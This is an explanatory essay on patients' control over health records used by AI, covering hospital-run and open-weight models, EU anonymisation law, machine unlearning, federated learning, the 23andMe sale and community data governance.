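In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare software themselves. An agent that works through the screen could see whatever is displayed there, including details that a request for only the medication list would have left out.

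A hospital has much more bargaining power than a single patient and can audit what its staff do. But this gives control to the hospital rather than the patient, who may never learn that the doctor used an AI.

### A model on the hospital's own machines

A hospital can download a model's weights and run it on its own computers. Retrieval, selection, the prompt and the answer then stay inside the hospital's network, and the hospital decides how long to keep the logs. Some of its IT staff can still read those logs, as can an attacker who breaks into the network.

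Using a downloadable model now means a fairly small loss of capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Either gap hardly matters for a question about two common drugs.

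Hardware may be a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per weight, which is too much for twelve data-centre chips with 80 GB each. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 15 GB and fits on a good consumer graphics card. But a small hospital that chose the smaller model would be further behind than Raschka's figures suggest.

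Chinese models' lead is also a political problem in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If the government follows this advice, the restrictions could affect hospitals with federal contracts.

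The risk to medical records depends on how the hospital uses the model. A model's weights are a file of numbers and can't send anything to China by themselves. Records could leave the hospital if it used a Chinese company's online service, or gave a local model tools that connect to the internet. The hospital can prevent this by blocking outgoing connections.

Blocking connections wouldn't protect against a backdoor that makes the model give wrong answers, but an American model could have one too. A hospital that distrusts Chinese developers can choose Ergo instead, though it is about three months behind.

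### Sending only what the question needs

Anthropic's consumer service already limits what it retrieves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reports that Claude requests only the categories likely to matter for a question, such as medications, allergies or doctors' notes, and can ask the user before looking further back. This reduces what Anthropic receives, but doctors' notes can still include psychiatric visits that are irrelevant to a question about an antibiotic. HealthEx, the intermediary, combines the patient's records from all connected providers, so it may handle more of the record than Anthropic does.

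Another option is to start from a copy on the patient's phone. According to Apple's *Health Records & Privacy*, an iPhone can download records directly from a healthcare provider and store them encrypted, protected by the owner's passcode. That protection doesn't cover data the patient then shares. If they connect Apple Health to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets its own copy of the data in the categories they choose.

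A stricter design would let a program on the phone or at the hospital read the whole record and send the outside model only the two drug names, the patient's age and a kidney test result. None of the five consumer services works this way. The outside model may not be needed for common pairs of drugs, because prescribing software has long checked them against a database.

The program could leave out something important. For example, clarithromycin can disturb the heart's rhythm, so it is risky for people with certain heart conditions, and a medication list may not show those conditions. Missing context is already a problem when patients write their own prompts, as Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, explains in Benton (2026), *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*.

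Under a more ambitious proposal, hospitals' AI agents would exchange conclusions instead of records. If another hospital had prescribed the simvastatin, the doctor's agent would ask that hospital's agent whether there is any reason not to give clarithromycin. The second agent would read its hospital's records and answer "yes", much as DataSHIELD returns statistics about patients without releasing their files.

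If one hospital's AI agent says only "yes" when asked whether a new drug conflicts with a patient's medication, the doctor can't check the answer, but a useful explanation would reveal what the patient takes. Repeated questions could reveal it too, because the pattern of conflicts across fifty drugs may narrow down the medication. For someone on HIV treatment, that could reveal the diagnosis. The hospitals would also have to confirm that they mean the same patient, verify each other's agents and agree who is responsible for a wrong answer.

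| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | Who sets the terms | What happens to the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient connects a consumer chatbot | The chatbot company | The company, within the law | They usually remain until the patient deletes them, or longer if a court orders it |
| Hospital hires a company | The company, under contract | The hospital and the company | The company keeps them for anything from no time to the whole contract |
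| Hospital runs its own model | Hospital staff with access | The hospital | The hospital decides |
| Only the necessary facts leave | The outside company, but it sees only those facts | Whoever designs the filter | The company may keep the few facts it received |

### Is it worth it for the patient?

Patients can gain a lot from using their own data. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that most health conversations with ChatGPT in the US happen outside normal clinic hours. A patient starting antibiotics at nine in the evening may have no doctor to ask about them.

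A consumer chatbot may also have access to more of a patient's records than the doctor's assistant, because the patient can connect it to several hospitals. If a different hospital prescribed the simvastatin, the patient's chatbot might find a conflict that the assistant missed. It might also raise a false alarm, because records often list drugs that a patient no longer takes.

In an American Medical Association survey that Christakis cites, 68% of US physicians supported patients using AI for questions about medications and side effects, but 46% would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret radiology results. Benton reports that Dale is happy for patients to use ChatGPT Health as long as they show him the conversation.

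Patients gain independence from the hospital because they can search and combine their records without asking anyone. Their only protections against the AI company are settings, deletion buttons and promises it may change. Christakis also found no way to move accumulated chats and memories from one service to another, which makes it difficult to switch to a competitor.

Connecting years of records to ask a single question about two drugs isn't worth the risk. The patient can type in the names of the drugs and any relevant conditions, then check the answer with a pharmacist. Connecting the records makes more sense for someone with a long illness who has been treated at several hospitals, especially if disclosure would do them little harm. Disclosure could do much more harm to someone whose record mentions HIV, or an abortion that a prosecutor might investigate.

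## Can a patient withdraw a record that a model has already learned from?

A patient can usually keep a record out of future training, but can rarely remove its influence from a model already trained on it. In Europe, the patient's claim on the model depends on whether the model still counts as personal data about them. Even if it does, the only sure way to remove a record's influence from a neural network is to retrain the network or the affected part of it. Quicker methods exist, but in tests, data that seemed to have been removed has reappeared.

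### Personal data for one holder but not another

The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from a bank failure and did not involve medicine or AI. After Spain's Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) explains that the SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Codes replaced the names, and Deloitte did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

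A lower court annulled that decision, but in September 2025 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set the annulment aside in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It held that coded data can be personal for an organisation with the key but not for one with no realistic way of identifying anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected their comments.

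Before the judgment, Stalla-Bourdillon argued in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (2025) that the comments should remain personal data even when Deloitte held them. The SRB was going to use Deloitte's analysis to assess specific people whose names it knew. The same happens when a hospital sends coded scans to a company and gets back a risk score for each patient. It doesn't normally happen when a company uses the scans only to train a general model.

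### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is no significant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from its weights, or obtain it by querying the model. Developers have to document this. Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, quote the board's list of what to document, which includes the attacks the developer considered, evidence that the model resists re-identification, and measurements of how likely identification is.

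The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 set three tests: *no record isolation*, *no linkage* and *no inference*. The third matters most for models, because weights aren't a table of records. It rules out conclusions that are both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and couldn't come from general knowledge. The test expressly covers prompting a model with known facts about a person to learn more about them.

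The board suggests testing whether a conclusion relies on a person's record by producing the data twice, with and without that record. If the conclusion works only with the record, the data relate to that person. Knolle and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but it is demanding for a large model because it requires retraining. A developer that has deleted the original records can instead try to show that general knowledge would support the same conclusion.

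A model can also fail to count as anonymous because of membership inference, which reveals whether someone's record was in the training data. The EDPB treats this as harmful in itself or as a possible step towards other inferences. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so a low average risk isn't enough if an attacker can reliably pick out ten cancer patients. But a correct guess about one person doesn't count if the attacker can't tell which guess was correct.

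A contract can't make a model anonymous. The board regards a contractual ban on re-identification as weaker than a legal one, because the parties can revise or ignore it. The RACOON hospitals' agreement that model weights are not patient data therefore doesn't settle whether the weights are anonymous. Users of the European Health Data Space (EHDS) are legally banned from re-identifying people, and the Council of the EU's draft of the Digital Omnibus cites this ban as the kind that can make identification unlikely.

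An anonymous model can also become personal data again if attacks improve enough, so the EDPB recommends repeating the assessment from time to time. It also expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed for re-identification. The guidelines could still change, because they are a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

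### From the hospital's files to a stranger's copy

Applied to federated learning, these rules give different answers for different holders.

| Data | Is it personal data? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the hospital | Yes | The hospital knows who the patients are |
| The hospital's model update | Probably, for the hospital; often for the aggregator | The hospital can compare it with its records, and the aggregator may be able to reconstruct some of them |
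| The combined model | Uncertain | It depends on what attacks can reveal about each patient |
| A copy of the model held by someone else | It depends on the holder | A relative who knows a patient's appointments can learn more than a stranger |

An aggregator that only processes updates on the hospital's instructions can't claim that the updates are anonymous for it, because data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor.

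The last row of the table also affects whoever shares the model. If a developer is reasonably likely to pass the model to someone who may be able to identify a patient, it is personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the developer. This makes publishing weights risky. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted a model with the details in an appointment reminder, it usually reproduced text from the patient's notes. A developer couldn't call such a model anonymous just because its own engineers don't know any of the patients.

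Lawyers disagreed about updates well before *EDPS v SRB*. *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 publications, only six of which directly connected the law with the technology. Some writers considered updates anonymous because the aggregator never sees the records and several processing steps separate it from them. Others considered updates personal data because they carry traces of the patients whose records produced them. Brauneck and colleagues favour the second view unless the hospitals add further protection. They call combined models probably personal in their summary but uncertain in their discussion.

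Flores Ceballos and colleagues propose treating every update as personal data unless the hospital's records were already anonymous, even if tests show a low risk. They recommend this rule for *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised programmes for testing AI that every EU country must have by August 2027. The rule is stricter than the law, which accepts an insignificant risk. But it is a sensible default for hospitals, because an update that seems safe today may be vulnerable to future attacks, and the hospital can't easily take it back.

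### Whom should the patient ask?

According to Jacquemin, the hospitals in a federated project are controllers, alone or jointly. A research consortium that chooses the goals and the design is also a controller. A company that only supplies computers is a processor, and the aggregator's role depends on what it decides.

The GDPR lets a patient send the request to any of the joint controllers. But the hospital may be the only one able to find the patient's record, and only the aggregator or the consortium can change the shared model, so a request can easily stall. Jacquemin recommends agreements that define each participant's responsibilities. These agreements should specify who pays for retraining, which could cost far more than deleting a file.

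The hospital also has to be able to find the record in the training set. If it removed the names and destroyed the key linking them to the records, the patient may be better protected from strangers but unable to withdraw.

### What a withdrawal stops

Withdrawing consent under the GDPR does not make earlier training unlawful, but the hospital must stop using the record for training. If the patient asks, it must also erase the data it was using for training, unless it has another legal basis. If the hospital relied on a public task or legitimate interests instead of consent, the patient can object. The hospital can normally keep the original record for the patient's care.

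The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A developer could invoke it if removing one patient's record meant repeating months of work. Its case is weaker if it could retrain a small part of the model overnight, so how the developer builds the model may affect what the patient can demand later. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR gives the patient no right to have it changed.

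Regulators can go further when training was unlawful from the start. Opinion 28/2024 says they can order a developer to erase the dataset or even the model. In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms built on data that the commission said the company had collected unlawfully. A patient who simply changes their mind can't expect such an order.

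The EHDS opt-out has even less effect on past use, because it leaves existing permits in force. The patient's data stay in the secure processing environment, and Misek and colleagues explain that removing them would make it impossible to check earlier analyses. This is a good reason to preserve the data behind a finished study, but a weaker one for letting a company start new training runs on the same data years after the patient opted out, which a ten-year permit could allow.

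The opt-out takes effect when the national system records it. If a paper form waits a week to be entered, any permit issued that week can still cover the patient's data. The opt-out is separate from an objection under the GDPR, so a patient who wants to stop both kinds of use may have to submit both. Patients won't be able to see which projects their data was left out of.

The duty to delete the data after a permit expires protects patients in general, but it also prevents a company from later retraining its model without one patient's record, because the company no longer has the other records.

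### Training again, in whole or in part

Full retraining is the simplest kind of *machine unlearning*, which means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer deletes the record and trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Nothing the new model reveals about the patient can come from the deleted record, so it should pass the EDPB's comparison for that record.

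To reduce the computation needed to remove a record, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining the models' predictions. Removing a record then means retraining only the model that used it. If training on all the records takes 100 hours, retraining a model on one of ten equal parts takes about 10 hours.

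The developer can reduce retraining time further by feeding in each part in stages and saving a copy of the weights before each stage. If a part has five stages of two hours each, removing a record takes from two hours, for one in the last stage, to ten hours, for one in the first. The average is six hours.

Much of the saving disappears when many patients withdraw, because their records are spread over more parts. If each record is equally likely to be in any part, the expected number of parts to retrain after *k* withdrawals is

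10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

| Withdrawals handled together | Parts to retrain, on average | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 65 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 88 |

Handling ten requests one at a time would take 100 hours. Batching them saves time, but each patient waits longer. The developer should also keep all of a patient's scans in the same part. Otherwise, one person with ten scans would affect 6.5 parts on average. More than a million people opted out of NHS data sharing in a single month, which would have affected every part of any national model.

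Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from only a tenth of the patients. If 20 patients in the dataset have a rare lung disease, each model is trained on about two of them. In the RACOON study of lung scans, combining separately trained models performed worse overall than training one shared model.

Adapters are another way to limit retraining. If a hospital starts with a language model trained on public text and uses patient records to train only a small adapter, it can discard the adapter and train a new one without the withdrawn record. This doesn't help if the record was also in the original model's training data.

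### Why a developer can't just subtract the record

*Approximate unlearning* is an attempt to cancel the record's influence on the finished model. The toy model with one weight shows why this is difficult. Its weight began at 0.3, and training on a record with input 2 and correct answer 1 raised it by 0.16 to 0.46. If the next record has input 1 and correct answer 1, training on it with the same step size raises the weight by 0.108, to 0.568.

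The patient now withdraws the first record. Subtracting that record's 0.16 from the weight gives 0.408, but training on the second record alone would have raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.44. The results differ because the first record also affected how much the model learned from the second. In a real model, one record can influence millions of later steps.

Some approximate methods train the model to do worse on the withdrawn record while preserving its performance on others. Others estimate how the record changed the model's weights and reverse that change. These methods can be much faster than retraining, but the resulting model only approximates one trained without the record.

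Simple models can be an exception. The linear regression that Das and colleagues used for knee pain depends only on sums over patients. The developer can subtract one patient's contribution from those sums and recalculate the coefficients. This gives exactly the same result as retraining without that patient, as long as someone still has the patient's data and the old sums.

Differential privacy reduces the need for unlearning, because with a small epsilon the existing model is fairly close to one trained without the patient. The guarantee weakens as more people withdraw. With an epsilon of 1, one patient's records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. For ten patients, that limit rises to about 22,000.

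### When hospitals trained the model together

Withdrawing a record from a federated model can create work for hospitals that never treated the patient. In the earlier example, hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records returned weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, and the average was 0.44. If the smallest hospital leaves after that round, the aggregator can average the other two weights and get about 0.467.

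After another round, this is no longer enough. The remaining hospitals both started that round from 0.44, so their new weights also reflect the records of the hospital that left. They would have to retrain from the first round to remove that influence completely. The same is true if a hospital stays but one of its patients withdraws.

The aggregator can shorten retraining by storing every hospital's updates from every round. When one hospital leaves, the aggregator replays the training without it, and the others run short training sessions to correct the stored updates. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct records from the stored updates. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, the aggregator never has the individual updates and can't use this method. Hospitals may therefore have to choose between hiding their updates and being able to remove them quickly.

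They could instead split into groups that each train a separate model, so that a withdrawal affects only one group. As with the ten parts, each model would learn from fewer patients.

### Is the record really gone?

Researchers often test unlearning with membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a record was in the training data. If the attack fails, they count the record as forgotten. But Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* that the usual attacks made unlearning look safer than it was. When they tailored attacks to individual records in image and language models, several unlearning methods reduced the privacy risk for some withdrawn records but raised it for others. Unlearning could also expose people whose records stayed in the training data.

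Information that a model has unlearned can return after routine compression. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took language models that had undergone unlearning and compressed them by storing each weight in four bits. When the unlearning method was also designed to preserve the model's general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Such methods change the weights very little, so the rounding involved in compression can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.48 to 0.46, rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.5. Hospitals may compress a model this way to fit it on their own hardware.

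*MedForget* (2025) tested four unlearning methods on medical models that handle both images and text. The methods struggled to remove information completely without making the models worse at diagnosis. The study also tried to recover the removed information by adding more and more context to the prompts. Models resisted this well when they had unlearned a broad category of data, such as everything from one institution, but were more vulnerable when they had unlearned something narrower, which is discouraging for a single patient who wants to withdraw.

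Stibbe and colleagues' random labels could make such tests more convincing. If an unlearned model still predicted withdrawn patients' labels better than chance, it would clearly retain some information about those patients. A result no better than chance would be weaker evidence that the records had been unlearned, because the model might have lost the label but not the diagnosis.

### Proving that the developer removed it

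An auditor can't prove from a model's weights alone that the model never learned from a particular record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training on different data can lead to practically the same weights. The auditor therefore has to check how the developer trained the model.

The developer could keep a signed list of hashes of its training records and retrain the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. The processor would certify which program ran, and the program's output would identify the list it used. An auditor could then confirm that the hash of the patient's record was not on that list. This still requires trust in the hardware, which attacks in 2025 weakened. Comparing hashes also wouldn't detect a slightly edited copy of the same clinical note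 elsewhere in the dataset.

Removing a record can draw attention to it. If the new model is much less confident about an X-ray than the old one, someone with access to both could guess that the patient withdrew and that the old model was trained on the X-ray. Replacing the model on a fixed schedule, and removing many records each time, would make such guesses harder.

The developer also has to replace every copy of the old model. This is fairly easy if hospitals use the model through the developer's servers. If the developer sold copies to hospitals, they have to install the new version, which a contract can require. If it published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using a model that learned from the patient's record.

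## Should control rest with individuals or with communities?

Control works best when individuals and communities share it. Patients can't assess every AI developer's request on their own. Their relatives' records can also reveal facts about them, and a model can harm a whole group without identifying anyone. A community can pay experts to examine a request and can refuse it for everyone. But it can also overrule members who disagree, so patients should still be able to keep their own records out of a project.

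### Why each patient should decide

Patients live with the consequences when their records leak, and they weigh those consequences differently. One person with HIV may want every researcher to have their file, while another may not have told their own family. Only individual choice can suit both of them. Individual choice also protects people from their neighbours. A woman who has had an abortion, for example, may not want a local council to decide who studies her record.

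However, deciding well takes time and expertise. A patient who spent ten minutes on each of 200 requests a year would need about 33 hours, and would still struggle to judge a developer's security. A personal data store can carry out the patient's decisions, but it doesn't make those decisions better informed.

### One person's DNA describes a family

A parent passes on half of their DNA to each child. If a patient has a harmful variant of the gene BRCA1, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Three siblings each inherit a random half of their mother's DNA, so the chance that none of them has a given piece is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Together they carry on average 87.5% of her DNA, so their combined test results can reveal most of it even if she never took a test.

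A 2023 breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe exposed many customers' data through their relatives' accounts. Attackers got into about 14,000 accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to collect data about other customers, however strong those customers' own passwords were. The breach affected 6.9 million people, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026).

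Requiring every relative's consent to a genetic test would be unworkable, because one cousin could stop another from taking it. Individual consent therefore can't fully protect genetic data, even when a company asks for consent carefully.

### A model can harm people who refused

Suppose an insurer trains a model on the records of 100,000 volunteers. The insurer learns from the model that people who take a certain drug and live in certain towns cost more to insure, and raises premiums for all of them. Someone in that group who refused to share their record also pays more, although the insurer never saw the record and identified no one.

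Biased hospital software has given patients of colour lower priority than white patients. Jacquemin argues that European data protection law largely misses such harms because it focuses on whether anyone can identify an individual. Jacquemin also warns that calling federated learning "privacy-enhancing" can make a project look ethical and distract from whether its purpose is good.

One reply is that discrimination law should deal with this, since the harm comes from the insurer's decision, not the training. A ban on using the prediction would protect everyone in the group, including those who refused, and researchers could still use the data to find better treatments. This works well for insurance, jobs and loans, but such laws have gaps. American law stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but doesn't stop life insurers. People who take a certain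 drug and live in a certain town may not count as a protected group, and they may never find out why their premium rose.

Discrimination law also does little about research that insults or stigmatises a people. In the 1990s, researchers in Arizona collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe for work on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The later studies themselves caused the harm, so the tribe needed a say before they began.

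### What happened to 23andMe's customers

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had about 13 million customers, more than 80% of whom had agreed to take part in medical research. The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up for the purpose. TTAM bid $305 million, and the drug company Regeneron bid $256 million.

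Customers had ticked a box to accept a privacy statement that they didn't have to open. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*, every version since 2007 had mentioned that personal information might be sold along with the company's assets. Some earlier versions also included a summary in which the company promised not to sell individual-level information without explicit consent.

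Neil Richards, the court's privacy ombudsman, thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer had understood the terms about a sale in bankruptcy. The law firm Loeb & Loeb objects in *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025) that a sale doesn't break the company's promises if the buyer takes over the company and keeps them. Both can be right, since the terms allowed the sale but a ticked box is poor evidence that customers wanted it.

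Five states, including California and Texas, never dropped their objections to the sale of 23andMe. Their laws require a genetic testing company to get separate, express consent before it transfers a customer's data to another person or a third party. California's lawyer told the court, "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party", according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025).

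23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary, which TTAM would then buy. The judge held that a subsidiary created to continue the business was not a third party, and that the state laws didn't restrict who could own such a subsidiary. Texas law gives people a property right in their samples and results, with "exclusive control" over them. The judge ruled that Texans kept this right because they could still delete their accounts, and that a customer who does nothing isn't exercising control. The property right therefore gave Texans no more power to stop the sale than other customers had.

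TTAM took over the saliva samples, the test results, and customers' names and email addresses. It also took on the company's existing promises, including letting customers delete their data and leave research. It added new promises, such as not sharing personal information with insurers and limiting future sales.

Richards wanted TTAM to get each customer's consent first. The judge refused, partly because customers would be dealing with the same business and staff, and partly because TTAM might have withdrawn. The parties could also have achieved the same result through a reorganisation plan, which didn't require consent but might have cost $20 million more.

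About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy. This shows that many people will use a simple right when they hear about a threat. But the right was no use to customers who had died, lost their passwords or ignored their email. Customers also could not choose between the bidders or bargain over the terms.

The states had more leverage, but they couldn't stop the sale. California dropped its appeal in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025). The money states later obtained was for the 2023 breach. Smalley (2026), in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, reports an $18 million settlement with 42 other attorneys general in July 2026 and California's own $6 million settlement in October, which still needed court approval.

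The business, now called 23andMe Research Institute, plans to let customers import their medical records and receive an AI-written health summary, according to STAT's *23andMe offers to connect users' DNA data with medical records* (2026). It also has a privacy board, which 23andMe describes as advising on data protection and new technologies, a weaker power than a veto.

### Cooperatives and trusts

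A *data cooperative* belongs to the people whose data it manages. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative that began in 2015, lets account holders become members, who each have one vote on how to run the cooperative. Each account holder still decides which research projects may use their data.

If 23andMe had been a cooperative, its customers could have voted on the two bids, though the court would still have had to consider the creditors. But if only 1,000 of 100,000 account holders vote, 501 can decide for everyone. A minority that makes up 5% of members also can't win a vote on its own, even if the proposed model would mainly harm that minority.

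In a *data trust*, trustees manage data and must act in the interests of the people it describes. Richards proposed a similar duty for 23andMe's buyer, which would have barred it from using data against customers' best interests. The judge declined to impose it because nobody had settled who would interpret the duty, who could enforce it or which tribunal would hear disputes. The people who set up a trust can settle those questions in its founding document. But trusts normally hold property, and the law mostly doesn't treat health information as property, so the trustees may have to rely on contracts.

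| Arrangement | Who votes | Who signs with the AI developer | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe before the sale | Shareholders | The company | Each customer, by leaving research or deleting the account |
| Cooperative such as MIDATA | Members, one vote each | The cooperative | The cooperative for everyone, and each person for their own data |
| Data trust | Usually nobody | The trustees | The trustees, and individuals if the trust's rules allow it |
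| First Nation using OCAP | Its citizens, through its own government | The First Nation or a body it authorises | The First Nation for everyone, and usually each person too |

### Indigenous data governance

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, controls how others collect and use it, and can see it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles much easier to enforce.

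In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere. The principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and they put more emphasis on what a project does for the people concerned. Each people has to decide who reviews requests and how, because neither set of principles is a procedure.

Ontario has a working example of community control. The research institute ICES holds the province's health records and can link them to the federal register of First Nations people. Researchers who want to use that link must submit a proposal to a data governance committee of the Chiefs of Ontario, which represents First Nations in the province, and the committee can reject it. The arrangement covers research in general, so a proposal to train an AI on the linked records would presumably go to the same committee.

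However, the general dataset also includes First Nations patients' records, without the link that identifies them as First Nations. A developer could probably train a model on the whole province's records without asking the committee, even though the model would learn from those patients and make predictions about them.

*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* argues that communities should be able to veto the use of an AI tool as well as the use of their data. It discusses a trial in Kenya, covering nearly 40,000 patient visits, in which an AI assistant led to 16% fewer mistakes in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The paper objects that Kenya's health system gained neither ownership nor control of the model. That is a fair complaint about the terms, but patients would have suffered more mistakes if a council had blocked the assistant. A veto is most useful as a threat that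 gets a community better terms, such as a share of the model or a say in what it predicts.

Community control also depends on who speaks for the community. A First Nation has a government to do this, but people with asthma, as a group, don't. A patient may also want to join a study that their council has rejected.

### What European experts think of citizens' role

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) gives individuals an opt-out and requires its governing bodies to involve the public. In *The European Health Data Space* (2026), researchers from Ghent and Amsterdam report interviews with 27 experts in 23 European countries, most of whom worked for national health institutes or health data agencies.

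Many of the experts welcomed the opt-out as a way to respect people's rights, but some didn't want people to use it. One wanted it to be "accessible, not too complicated, not too much in your face either". Another preferred that people not even think about opting out, because many refusals could make research results useless.

They also disagreed about giving citizens a role in governance. Some wanted the public to help decide hard questions, such as when the state may override an opt-out. Others doubted that participation would be meaningful, or worried that patient groups would favour research on their own diseases. One pointed out that people are busy and want a system they can trust without having to worry about it.

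That last point is a good argument for representatives, but not for leaving everything to officials. The researchers interviewed no ordinary citizens for this study and found that experts often assume people mainly fear re-identification. Some people object instead to what their data is used for. Recently, a pseudo-scientific group with racist aims used anonymised data from UK Biobank, a large British research database.

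### Paying people for their data

Some projects propose paying contributors directly. Yune and Balan (2026), in *FLAI Protocol*, describe a form of federated learning that rewards people through a blockchain. It gives each contributor a score:

S = Q × C × (1 + βP) × N × R

Q is the quality of the contributor's update, as judged by other participants. C is the share of all categories, such as diagnoses, that appear in their data. P measures promptness, and β sets how much promptness counts. N is the logarithm of one plus the number of records, and R is the contributor's reputation. Each person's share of the reward pool is proportional to their score.

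Suppose one person has 100 records covering two of ten diagnoses, another has 10,000 records covering four, and they are otherwise equal. The first has C = 0.2 and N = 4.6, and the second has C = 0.4 and N = 9.2. The second person's score is four times as high, so the two would split a $100 pool $20 to $80. The logarithm stops large contributors from taking nearly all of the pool.

But C counts how many diagnoses someone has data on, not how rare they are. A patient with one rare disease could earn less than a patient with several common ones, even though the rare case may be more useful for training the model. The score also sets each contributor's weight in the shared model, so the patient with the rare disease would have less influence on it.

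In Yune and Balan's tests, participants who tried to earn rewards without doing useful work got less than 1% of the total. The health test used simulated data from wearable devices and medical records, so it doesn't show what real patients would earn.

Payments would probably be small. TTAM paid $305 million for 23andMe, or about $23 per customer, and that price included the brand and the rest of the business. An offer of $20 means little to a wealthy patient but may persuade someone who can't pay an electricity bill, so poorer people would take on more of the privacy risk. A seller's relatives would share some of that risk without getting any of the money.

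It can also seem unfair for a company to profit from records it got for nothing. But paying each patient isn't the only remedy.

### Sharing the benefits through health systems

If a company paid €10 million to use ten million people's records, each person would get €1. A public health system could spend the same €10 million on scanners or nurses, and patients wouldn't have to sell their privacy to benefit. Three US states already charge companies more than universities for health data, according to *The European Health Data Space*.

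European access bodies can't raise money this way, because the EHDS lets them charge fees to cover costs but not to make a profit. The researchers suggest that access bodies could instead negotiate discounts or early access for products that benefited significantly from the data. Civil society groups have also called for research results to be made public and for medicine prices to be capped.

Revenue sharing has a precedent in Britain, where the AI company Sensyne Health agreed to pay Oxford's hospitals royalties from a project on asthma drugs. However, royalties and discounts have value only if a product succeeds, and Sensyne nearly ran out of money in 2022. A fixed fee is safer for a hospital, but the hospital would miss out on most of the gain if its patients' records led to a very profitable drug.
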